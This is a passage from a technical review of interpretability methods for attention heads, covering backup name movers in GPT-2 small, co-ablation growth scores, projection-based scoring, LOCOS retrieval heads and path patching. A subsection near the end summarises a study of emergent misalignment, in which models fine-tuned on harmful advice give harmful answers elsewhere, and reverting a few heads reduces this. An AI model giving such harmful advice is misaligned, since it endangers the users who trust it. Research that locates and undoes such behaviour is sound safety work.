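Suppose the answer's logit is the sum of what three units write. Unit a writes 1. Unit b, in a later layer, writes 1 minus a's output, so it writes 0 in the intact model and 1 when a is removed. Unit n always writes 0.

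In a second model, units c and d are active duplicates. Both write 1, and a later component subtracts any excess over 1.

The gradient score in the table multiplies a unit's output by the slope of the final logit with respect to that output.

| Unit | Projection score | Gradient score | Loss on removing it alone | Loss on removing it after its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (partner b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
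| b (partner a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n (tested with a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c or d (partners) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Single removals make all of these units look unimportant. Projection does better with the duplicates, scoring each 1, but it scores both the backup b and the irrelevant unit n zero. Only the last column separates b from n. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the problem to an assumption behind common tests of explanations that removing one component has the same effect whatever state the others are in.

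### Removing the name movers as a group

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by checking for copies of the name movers that they had missed. They knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once and expected the model to fail the IOI task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors.

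They labelled as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the knockout. They call this choice arbitrary. The rule selects heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much it grew, so a head with the same small effect before and after could also qualify.

The usual test of a circuit would not have revealed that these heads were missing. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backup heads and no negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit did not need backups because it still had its name movers.

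They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If the full model performs better, the circuit is missing something. The simpler circuit failed this test when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, while the 26-head circuit passed. But when they used a greedy search to look for the worst set to remove, even the 26-head circuit differed from the full model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

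### Measuring the growth in a head's effect

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the group knockout into a score for every head. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For each other head $u$, the method measures the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model, then the effect of removing it when $S$ is already gone, and subtracts:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal E(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal E(z - z_{\{u\}}).$$

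Here $z$ is the vector of all logits in the intact model, and a subscript lists the heads removed. $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it at zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little.

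If the answer has probability 0.5 in the toy model, removing b after a has been removed lowers one logit by 1 and gives $\mathcal E = 0.25$. Removing b from the intact model gives 0, so b's growth is 0.25. The growth of n is 0. A head that matters equally whether or not a has been removed also gets 0, however important it is.

#### Why intact-model scores can fail

The paper proves that no score can always find a dormant backup if it uses only a single unit's activation in the intact model, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing that unit alone.

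The proof is an example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Units b and n both have an activation of 1, and a later component computes the answer's logit as

$$q + (1-q)\,b .$$

With $q = 1$, the slope with respect to b is $1-q = 0$, and removing b changes nothing. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula, so any score built from these three measurements must give b and n the same value. With $q = 0$, removing b eliminates the whole logit, while removing n still changes nothing. In this version, b writes at full strength even when $q = 1$, but a later component doesn't use its output.

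The result shows only that such a case can exist, and it covers only measurements of one unit at a time. The slope with respect to b changes as soon as $q$ changes, so measuring how two units combine would distinguish b from n without removing anything. Real backups also tend to be detectable in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers finds the documented backups almost as well as the growth score does. Ranking them by their attention from the final position to the right name does slightly better, but requires knowing what name movers do.

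#### All orders of interaction at once

A backup might respond only when two or three primary heads are missing together, in which case testing it against each primary head separately would miss it. The growth measurement includes such effects automatically. Let $D(M)$ be the change in the logits when the heads in $M$ are removed. As with the cross-interactions in the previous section, $D(M)$ is the sum of one term for every non-empty subset of $M$. For a candidate $u$ and two primary heads $s$ and $t$,

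$$D(u,s,t) = D(u)+D(s)+D(t)+I_{us}+I_{ut}+I_{st}+I_{ust},$$

$$D(s,t) = D(s)+D(t)+I_{st}.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the effect of removing $u$ when $s$ and $t$ are already gone. Every term without $u$ cancels, which leaves

$$D(u) + I_{us}+I_{ut}+I_{ust}.$$

The first term is the effect of $u$ in the intact model, so the difference between the two states is exactly the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the primary set. The same cancellation works for a set of any size.

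With three name movers, there are seven such interactions for each candidate. Measuring them separately would take twice as many runs per candidate for each name mover added to the set. The growth score takes only two runs per candidate, for a total of 283 runs beyond the intact one across the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. A version that adds up only the pairwise interactions takes 567 runs and ranks the backups slightly worse.

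However, the method gives only the total, in which interactions can cancel. The exact result also concerns the change in the logits, while the score compares only sizes, so a head whose effect reversed from $v$ to $-v$ would show zero growth despite a large change.

### How well it recovers the IOI backups

The test on GPT-2 small used 96 prompts from one template, removed heads by zeroing them, and treated the eight documented backups as the right answers. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

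| Measure | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Best gradient score | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Projection on Mary minus John | | | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact and damaged models. Measuring only the damaged model doesn't separate heads that have just become important from heads that always were. Once a researcher takes the difference between the two models, removal and gradients do about equally well.

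An ROC-AUC of 0.941 can make the ranking look better than it is when only eight of 141 candidates are documented backups. The top eight heads by growth include four of them, and the top twenty include about six. That is far better than chance, which would put fewer than one in the top eight, but half of the top eight are still wrong by this standard. Some of those may be backups that Wang and colleagues didn't label.

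Removing other heads doesn't expose the backups, even when it does similar damage. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal harmed the task, and in how far it moved the output. With these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40. With the name movers as the primary set, freezing the scale of every normalisation layer raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so the final normalisation doesn't explain the result either.

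#### Do the recovered heads do the repairing?

Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although their direct contributions had added up to 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. So the documented backups supplied about half of the heads' compensation. Much of the rest presumably came from weaker suppression by the negative name movers.

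To test whether the response matters, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the chosen heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal.

| Heads held fixed | Further fall in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by best intact gradient score | 1.36 | 0 |
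| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads chosen by growth clearly carry some of the repair. But a large fall doesn't show that heads are backups, since the set chosen by the gradient score contains no documented backups and produced a larger fall. Holding a negative name mover at its intact output would also cause a large fall, because the head would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength.

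The completeness test gives similarly mixed support. The score is the gap between how much removing the name movers hurts the full model and how much it hurts a circuit. For a circuit without backups the gap was 0.47, and adding the top eight heads by growth cut it to 0.24. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding heads with large effects in the damaged model, regardless of growth, cut the gap further, to 0.18. That set includes only one documented backup, so a small gap after one removal doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

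The same paper also reports most of an experiment that Section 5 left open, which tests whether backup heads respond gradually or switch on at a threshold. The researchers scaled down the name movers' whole output in steps of a quarter, and the average loss from then removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost perfectly even and starts with the first step, so the backups as a group were already connected to the name movers in the intact model. An average over eight heads could still hide individual thresholds at different points.

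### Projecting twice

The best result in the first table came from computing every head's projection score, removing the name movers, computing the scores again and ranking heads by the increase. This takes only two runs of the model, so projection scores can easily reveal a dormant backup in the second run even though it scores zero in the first.

The 0.971 is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after the knockout, which is nearly what this method measures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore also built a reference set from the intact model alone, made up of five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, but contribute little. Three are documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, are new. On this set, the increase in projection score reached 0.985 and the growth score 0.983, so the two methods did equally well.

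Selecting heads by this increase also picks out negative name mover 10.7, whose score rises because it stops writing against the answer. Such heads are easy to distinguish from dormant backups by their starting score, which is well below zero for a negative name mover and near zero for a backup.

The harder requirement is a known answer direction. The growth score doesn't need one because it uses the whole output distribution, which could matter for behaviours that don't come down to a choice between two words. In a simulation where the backups' effects pointed less and less towards the answer, the growth score stayed at about 0.90, while a gradient score for the answer, computed after the removal, fell from 0.95 to 0.59. On the IOI task, less than 1% of each documented backup's effect on the output lies along the difference between the two names, but that was enough for projection to find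 the backups.

### Other models and the choice of primary set

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so the researchers used a different test on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used each method to choose ten more heads, and measured how much removing all fourteen reduced the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

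Choosing heads by growth did more damage than choosing at random in all eight models. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times that of a random choice, or about 3.6 times without Qwen2.5-7B, which had a ratio of 22. A gradient method applied to the intact model averaged 6.9, so choosing by growth has no advantage here, unlike on the IOI task. This may be because a method can score well on this test by finding any heads that matter for induction, whether or not they were dormant.

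Another test compared each head's growth with the repair it contributed, measured by holding that head fixed. It covered four kinds of primary heads in GPT-2 small, with three sets of prompts for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Growth is therefore useful for finding candidate heads but is a poor estimate of how much each one repairs.

The method needs the primary set as an input and doesn't find it. An incomplete set can still work well, as supplying just one of the three name movers gave an ROC-AUC of 0.94. Irrelevant heads do more harm, and adding four to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74. Trying every set of three among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require checking nearly half a million sets.

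Projection can also help here. Among the heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, the three with the highest projection scores are the name movers. But projection would miss heads that affect the answer only through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, and these may have backups too.

### Two kinds of backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effect of each documented backup head changes when the name movers are removed. For several heads, it hardly changes. As in the previous section, they took the replacement outputs from sentences about three unrelated names and measured the total effect on the logit difference.

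| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
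| 11.2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |

Resemblance to a name mover is a poor guide to which heads will compensate when the name movers are knocked out. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers contribute about the same before and after the knockout. Two of them, 10.10 and 10.1, look more like small additional name movers than reserves, and could have passed the 2% threshold after the knockout even if their contributions hadn't grown. The largest changes are in heads that behave less like name movers, especially 11.2, which goes from harming the answer to helping it.

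The growth score could miss a head like 11.2. The head's squared effect, measured along the logit difference alone, shrinks from 0.13 to 0.06, which would count as negative growth.

These results are partly consistent with the ROC-AUC of 0.941. The summed losses from removing the eight heads one at a time rise from 0.45 to 1.51 in the table above, and from about 0.37 to 0.82 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, so the group compensates in both studies. A high ROC-AUC also doesn't require every backup to grow much, as long as most other heads grow less. But about six of the eight heads rank in the top twenty, so at least one of the three steady heads must usually be there, and this remains unexplained.

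#### Ablation, metric or prompts?

The type of ablation is a plausible cause, as it was for head 10.6's weak response when Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names. The name movers probably still copy a name in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, so replacing their output with the output from that sentence would preserve the signal that some head has copied a name. Zeroing their output removes this signal, which may normally suppress the backup heads.

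*Conditional Co-Ablation* tried other replacements, and its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. But it drew them from all positions in the sentences, and the name movers copy names mainly at the last position, so those tests would have removed the signal as well. The original knockout provides evidence on the other side. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which should also preserve the signal, and they still saw weak contributors become strong ones.

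The choice of metric also matters, and the evidence for this is clearer. In the zero-ablation data, the backups' direct contributions grew by 1.11 in total, but the losses from removing them one at a time grew by only 0.45. When one backup is removed, the other backups and the negative name movers can adjust again. A head such as 10.10 might therefore write more towards "Mary" after the name movers are removed without its total effect changing.

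Prompts seem the least likely explanation, since two other templates gave ROC-AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. However, the main template always puts the right name first, whereas the code behind Vaidyanathan and colleagues' dataset produces both orders, and a head like 11.2 might well respond differently to each.

To settle this, someone would have to measure the direct and total effects of each of the eight heads on the same prompts, first with the name movers' outputs zeroed and then with those outputs replaced. Until then, it is safer to say that 10.6 and 10.2 act as backups than that all eight do.

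### Testing pairs and groups for redundancy

When there is no obvious primary set, researchers can remove components in pairs and compute the cross-interaction, which is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is positive for a head and its backup, and negative for two components in a chain.

Groups of heads work the same way. Zeroing the three name movers together caused a drop of 0.28, and zeroing the eight backups together caused a drop of 0.30, but zeroing all eleven caused a drop of 1.30. That is 0.72 more than the two separate drops combined, and the difference reflects redundancy that removing either group alone did not reveal.

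The sign can also reveal unsuspected overlaps. In the Greater-Than circuit, MLP layer 2 overlaps with layer 3 as well as with layer 1, whose overlap with layer 2 was described in the previous section. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating layers 2 and 3 together caused a loss 0.13 greater than the sum of their separate losses. Ablating layer 0 together with any one of the next three layers caused a loss smaller than the sum, as expected if the layers form a chain.

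The sign is easy to read backwards. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the pair test on a small transformer that recognises the sprays of particles left by top quarks. They zeroed each of the 15 pairs among six important heads and measured the fall in the model's confidence. The table shows some of the results, with single-head losses calculated from the sums they report. "L0H1" is head 1 of layer 0.

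| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3, L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3, L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L0H1, L1H3 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| L1H3, L0H2 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.25 | +0.02 |

If one head partly compensated when the other was missing, the single losses would be small and the joint loss would be larger than their sum, as with the name movers and their backups. Rai and Ganguly cite such compensation to interpret the large negative values as redundancy, but it would have the opposite effect.

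The numbers for heads in the same layer also look wrong. In all four such pairs, removing both heads hurts performance by the same amount, to within rounding, as removing only the second one listed. If these numbers are right, removing L0H1, one of the two most important heads in the model, does no further harm once the weaker L0H2 is gone. A more likely explanation is a programming error in which masking the second head in a layer unmasked the first.

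In the remaining 11 pairs, the two heads are in different layers, and the difference ranges from −0.44 to +0.02. None of these pairs looks like a head and its backup. The four with the most negative differences all include L0H1. Later heads use L0H1's output, so these four pairs fit a chain, where one head depends on another, better than they fit redundancy.

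## How well does projection pick out important heads in practice?

Researchers mostly use projection to shortlist heads for testing. They score every head in one run of the model, then remove the top scorers and check whether the behaviour gets worse. The strongest such results come from Gema and colleagues, who looked for heads that let a model find an answer in a long text. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), adds a comparison between relevant and irrelevant parts of the text.

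### Scoring a head by what it writes

The standard attention-based method for finding such retrieval heads credits a head when it attends most strongly to a token in the relevant passage and the model then outputs that token. This works when the model copies its answer from the text the head attends to. It works badly on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence (the needle) in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text and asks a question that requires understanding it. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to Kiasma (a museum in Helsinki), and the question might ask who has been to Finland. The top head's score under the attention-based method drops from 0.97 on a literal copying test to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

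LOCOS instead splits each head's projection score by source position, leaving out the final normalisation. Position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y\cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

to the answer token $y$. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, the head's score at that answer token is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}}\phi_j .$$

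The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The final score is the average over the answer tokens the model got right.

In an example with illustrative numbers, Gema and colleagues take "Yuki" as the answer. One head puts an attention weight of only 0.08 on "Kiasma", but what it writes from there contributes 1.3 to "Yuki". A head with a weight of 0.30 would contribute nothing if its output were perpendicular to the direction for "Yuki".

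| Source | Tokens | Total contribution to "Yuki" | Contribution per 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 12 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Rest of the text | 2,988 | 58.3 | 0.23 |

The LOCOS score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. The head's ordinary projection score would be 63, more than 90% of it from text outside the needle. The success of LOCOS is therefore evidence for projection combined with this contrast, and plain projection could rank heads quite differently.

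The example also doesn't show that this head determines who lives next to the museum. If the name appears earlier in the needle, another head may already have copied it to the position of "Kiasma". The score credits the head that copies the name to the output, even if another head first moved it to that position.

### Removing the top-ranked heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models, and OLMo-3.1-32B. They ablated the top heads on 800 trials they hadn't used to score the heads, and graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one. With no heads ablated, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

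| How they chose the 50 heads to ablate in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L afterwards |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention alone, with the same needle contrast | 0.148 |
| Standard attention method, scored on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Standard attention method, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| At random | At least 0.358 |

Ablating just the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321. With 50 heads ablated, five of the six models scored close to zero, and Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077. The models still recalled facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as before, so the ablation hadn't damaged all their abilities.

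The attention-only control is the most informative row because it differs from LOCOS only in using the attention weight $A_{ij}$ in place of $\phi_j$. By this comparison, about half of LOCOS's lead over the best standard method in Qwen3-8B comes from the needle contrast and half from projection. Across the six models, projection beat the control in three, roughly tied in two and lost in one. In Qwen3-32B the gap was large, at 0.077 against 0.346. Projection therefore makes the method more reliable, but attention with a good contrast performs well without it.

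The heads also mattered on other tasks. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. But across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads picked by the standard attention method did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

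### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads that write towards the answer. To test whether removing any such heads would hurt the answer, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They argue that these heads also write strongly towards the answer, but from outside the needle. Removing them did no more damage than removing random heads, which suggests that writing towards the answer isn't enough to make a head important.

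I would put less weight on this control than they do, for two reasons.

Heads that read the needle and write against the answer, as copy-suppression heads do, also get negative scores, and removing those should help. The ablation also leaves the head running but replaces its query with an average one, which spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. A head that has to find twelve particular tokens can no longer do so, but one that gathers small contributions from thousands of tokens could work much as before.

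The random control could be stricter too. LOCOS heads sit mostly in late layers in several of the models, while the random heads came from any layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends adding random sets drawn from the same layers. It also warns against natural-looking code that zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

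### The Gemma reversal and the late-layer bias

In Gemma-3-27B, ablating heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than ablating heads chosen by LOCOS. With 20 heads ablated, ROUGE-L was 0.118 for the attention-only control and 0.369 for LOCOS. The tuned-lens correction closed much of this gap, but only when many heads were ablated.

One possible cause is the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies to each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The LOCOS formula projects the output without this normalisation, and so does the tuned-lens version. But projection beat attention on Gemma-3-12B, which has the same normalisation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

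A second worry is that projection favours late heads, since fewer layers can alter their output. In all three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads (heads that share keys and values) are in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues found that most high scorers in Gemma-3-27B were still late when they used the tuned lens. They also tried activation patching on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's output from the intact prompt, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The top ten heads by this test were also mostly late.

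The patching check probably has a similar bias, so it is less reassuring than it seems. In the IOI circuit, restoring one early head on a contrasting prompt had almost no effect because the rest of the chain was still missing, and the name movers ranked highest. Late heads would therefore tend to rank above early heads in this test even if the early heads were essential.

The two methods also chose mostly different heads. Their top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This overlap is well above chance in models with hundreds of heads, but low for two lists meant to identify the most important ones. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS picked several heads in layer 0 that patching did not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or parallel heads may make each one redundant.

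Some disagreement is expected, because restoring one head on a damaged prompt is a different test from removing 50 heads on an intact one. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) draws the same distinction and measures the effect on behaviour by removing growing sets of heads.

Projection counts only what each head writes towards the answer, which is sometimes an advantage. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. Patching a clean output into a head that detects the contradiction removes the conflict, so that head looks as though it had resolved the contradiction. Projection avoids this false positive, but a circuit meant to cover the whole mechanism should also include the detecting head.

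### Why a set can matter more than its members

Gema and colleagues describe their top heads as collectively causal, but don't claim that each one is essential. Suppose six heads each add 1 logit to the right answer's lead, and the rest of the model puts a wrong answer ahead by 3. If the other contributions stay fixed, removing one head leaves the right answer ahead by 2, while removing all six puts the wrong answer ahead by 3.

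| Heads removed | Right answer's lead | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | −1 | Wrong |

No single head is necessary, but removing any four changes the answer. This can happen without backup heads, because the heads' contributions add up and the model's wording changes only once the original answer loses its lead over the alternatives. ROUGE-L scores that wording, so it can miss the loss of a single head that would show up in a logit. Backup heads make the loss even harder to detect because they compensate for the removed head.

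The opposite mistake is to treat every head in a set as important because removing the whole set does damage. If ten of the 50 heads carry the answer, removing all 50 destroys it regardless of what the other 40 do. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) addresses both problems by building the set one head at a time. At each step, it suppresses the head whose removal causes the largest additional loss while the earlier heads remain suppressed. This can find a head that individual tests miss because another head compensates when it is suppressed.

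*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) found a similar problem with MLP layers. It examined errors where models wrote a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. Projecting each MLP layer's output onto the difference between the two signs showed that late layers determined the sign in all five models tested. Subtracting a single direction from the residual stream then corrected 13 of 14 errors of one kind in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contributed to the sign, and one sign led the other by a median of 17.8 logits. Projection found the right region in both models, but the location alone didn't predict how hard the sign would be to change.

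### A contrary result that isn't about projection

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, conclude that direct logit attribution is poorly suited to finding circuits. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads a table of numbers and writes a formula that fits it. To find the components behind the sine operator, they used a search that tests whole sets at once, and it found a circuit of 57 heads and other components, about half of the part they searched.

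They compared this search with a ranking they call direct logit attribution. Starting from a model with every component patched, they restored components in order of rank. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of its components back before it performed well enough. The ranking therefore produced much larger circuits than the search did.

But their ranking measures total effect rather than projection. They patched out one component at a time, let the effect carry through the rest of the model, and recorded how much the logit changed. They also searched only the encoder, which processes the input numbers. A separate decoder generates the formula, so encoder heads have no direct path to the logits, and an ordinary projection score wouldn't apply to them.

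The result is still evidence against building circuits from any ranking of single components. If several components form a chain, restoring them has no effect until all of them are back, and a ranking won't necessarily place them next to each other. Projection rankings have the same weakness and also miss the early components in the chain. This experiment doesn't measure how much better or worse they would do.

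### Following projection with an intervention

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use projection only to narrow the search for important heads. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs in the sequence rose from 50 to 150. They also computed how much each head's projection onto the difference between the two words changed. They kept the 192 heads with the largest changes, half of the model's total, and cut these to 48 by intervening on each head separately. Finally, they built sets of up to 12 heads, testing each candidate together with those already chosen.

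Ablating the resulting sets of heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets from the same layers. Eight heads chosen the same way on yes-or-no prompts also mattered in an ordinary-language task, choosing which of two claims is supported by more reports. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets.

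Li and colleagues also prove when the first step is safe. If the true effect of intervening on a set of heads differs from the sum of their projection changes by at most $\varepsilon$, then projection predicts both the loss from ablation and the gain from patching to within $\varepsilon$. They stress that they are assuming $\varepsilon$ is small, and self-repair is one reason this assumption can fail. Keeping half of all heads is a cautious way to use projection, though it can still discard a head whose influence is entirely indirect.

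*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* used projection to choose which heads to steer and compared that choice with others. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering the heads selected by projection, and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads not selected by projection was worse still. Selecting heads with a gradient-based score that includes later layers worked about as well as projection. Different sets of heads can do the same job, so this similar performance doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that both scores find essentially the same heads.

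#### A Sudoku model

An intervention can also test an explanation of what a head does. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, with one output token for each digit in each cell. Some heads attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. Projecting their outputs onto the output tokens suggested that these heads lower the logits of digits already present in the regions they attend to and raise those of missing digits.

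If a head suppresses illegal moves only in its own region, removing it should make illegal moves more likely there and nowhere else. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this by replacing the outputs of three heads with their averages and measuring the logits of illegal moves.

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
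| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The prediction held for all three. Later layers could still compensate for the ablation, so these figures measure the effect that remained after any repair, which projection alone could not have shown. The comparison region also rules out that the ablation just raised the logits of illegal moves everywhere.

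The sizes of projections need more careful interpretation. The same model's last MLP layer has 91 neurons that become active when only one digit fits a particular cell. Projecting their output weights gave an average boost of 3.0 logits to that cell's tokens, but ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4. These figures may well be consistent, because a neuron's output is its output weights multiplied by its activation. An activation about 3.8 above average would account for the difference.

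#### Heads behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the heads responsible in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned respectively on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. No single output token stands for misalignment, so they used the direction given by the average difference between the residual stream on misaligned and aligned answers.

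To score each head, they copied its output from the fine-tuned model into the original model, recomputed the following layers, and measured how much closer the residual stream at layer 23 moved to the misalignment direction, by cosine similarity. Unlike a projection score, this intervention captures the head's effects through other components up to that layer. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

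The direction might still reflect the style of the answers more than their harmfulness. So Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with those from the original model, then let the fine-tuned model write answers freely. A separate language model judged which answers were misaligned.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads reverted | With five random heads from the same layers reverted |
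|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting the heads reduced misaligned answers without making the answers less coherent, so the heads affect behaviour as well as the internal direction. The effect was weakest in the medical model, where copying the five heads into the original model had reproduced only about a fifth of the full shift towards the misalignment direction, compared with about half in the other two models. Each percentage comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts. In the medical model, the advantage of reverting these heads over random ones is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points).

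## Which methods follow a head's effect through later layers?

A projection score measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, but several other methods also include its effects through later layers. Each method lets some parts of the model change while holding others at their values from the intact run. The choice of which parts to hold fixed determines whether the method can find an upstream head such as an S-inhibition head, an output that later layers erase, or a dormant backup head.

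### Path patching

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, takes four runs of the model.

1. Run the contrasting prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and do the same.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its output from step 1 and every other head fixed at its output from step 2. MLP layers recompute. Record what the receiver, such as a name mover's query, would have been.
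4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

The first two runs can be reused for every sending head, so each further head requires only two more. Step 3 prevents other heads from compensating between the sender and the receiver, but step 4 allows compensation after the receiver. If the new query makes a name mover fail to attend to "Mary", head 10.7 will subtract less and the measured effect will shrink. Such compensation can't happen when the receiver is the final stream.

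Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. A model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0,$$

where all four $x$'s are normally the same input. Each copy belongs to one route. To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't use $f_0$'s output, a researcher changes $x_3$ alone and checks that the model's output stays the same.

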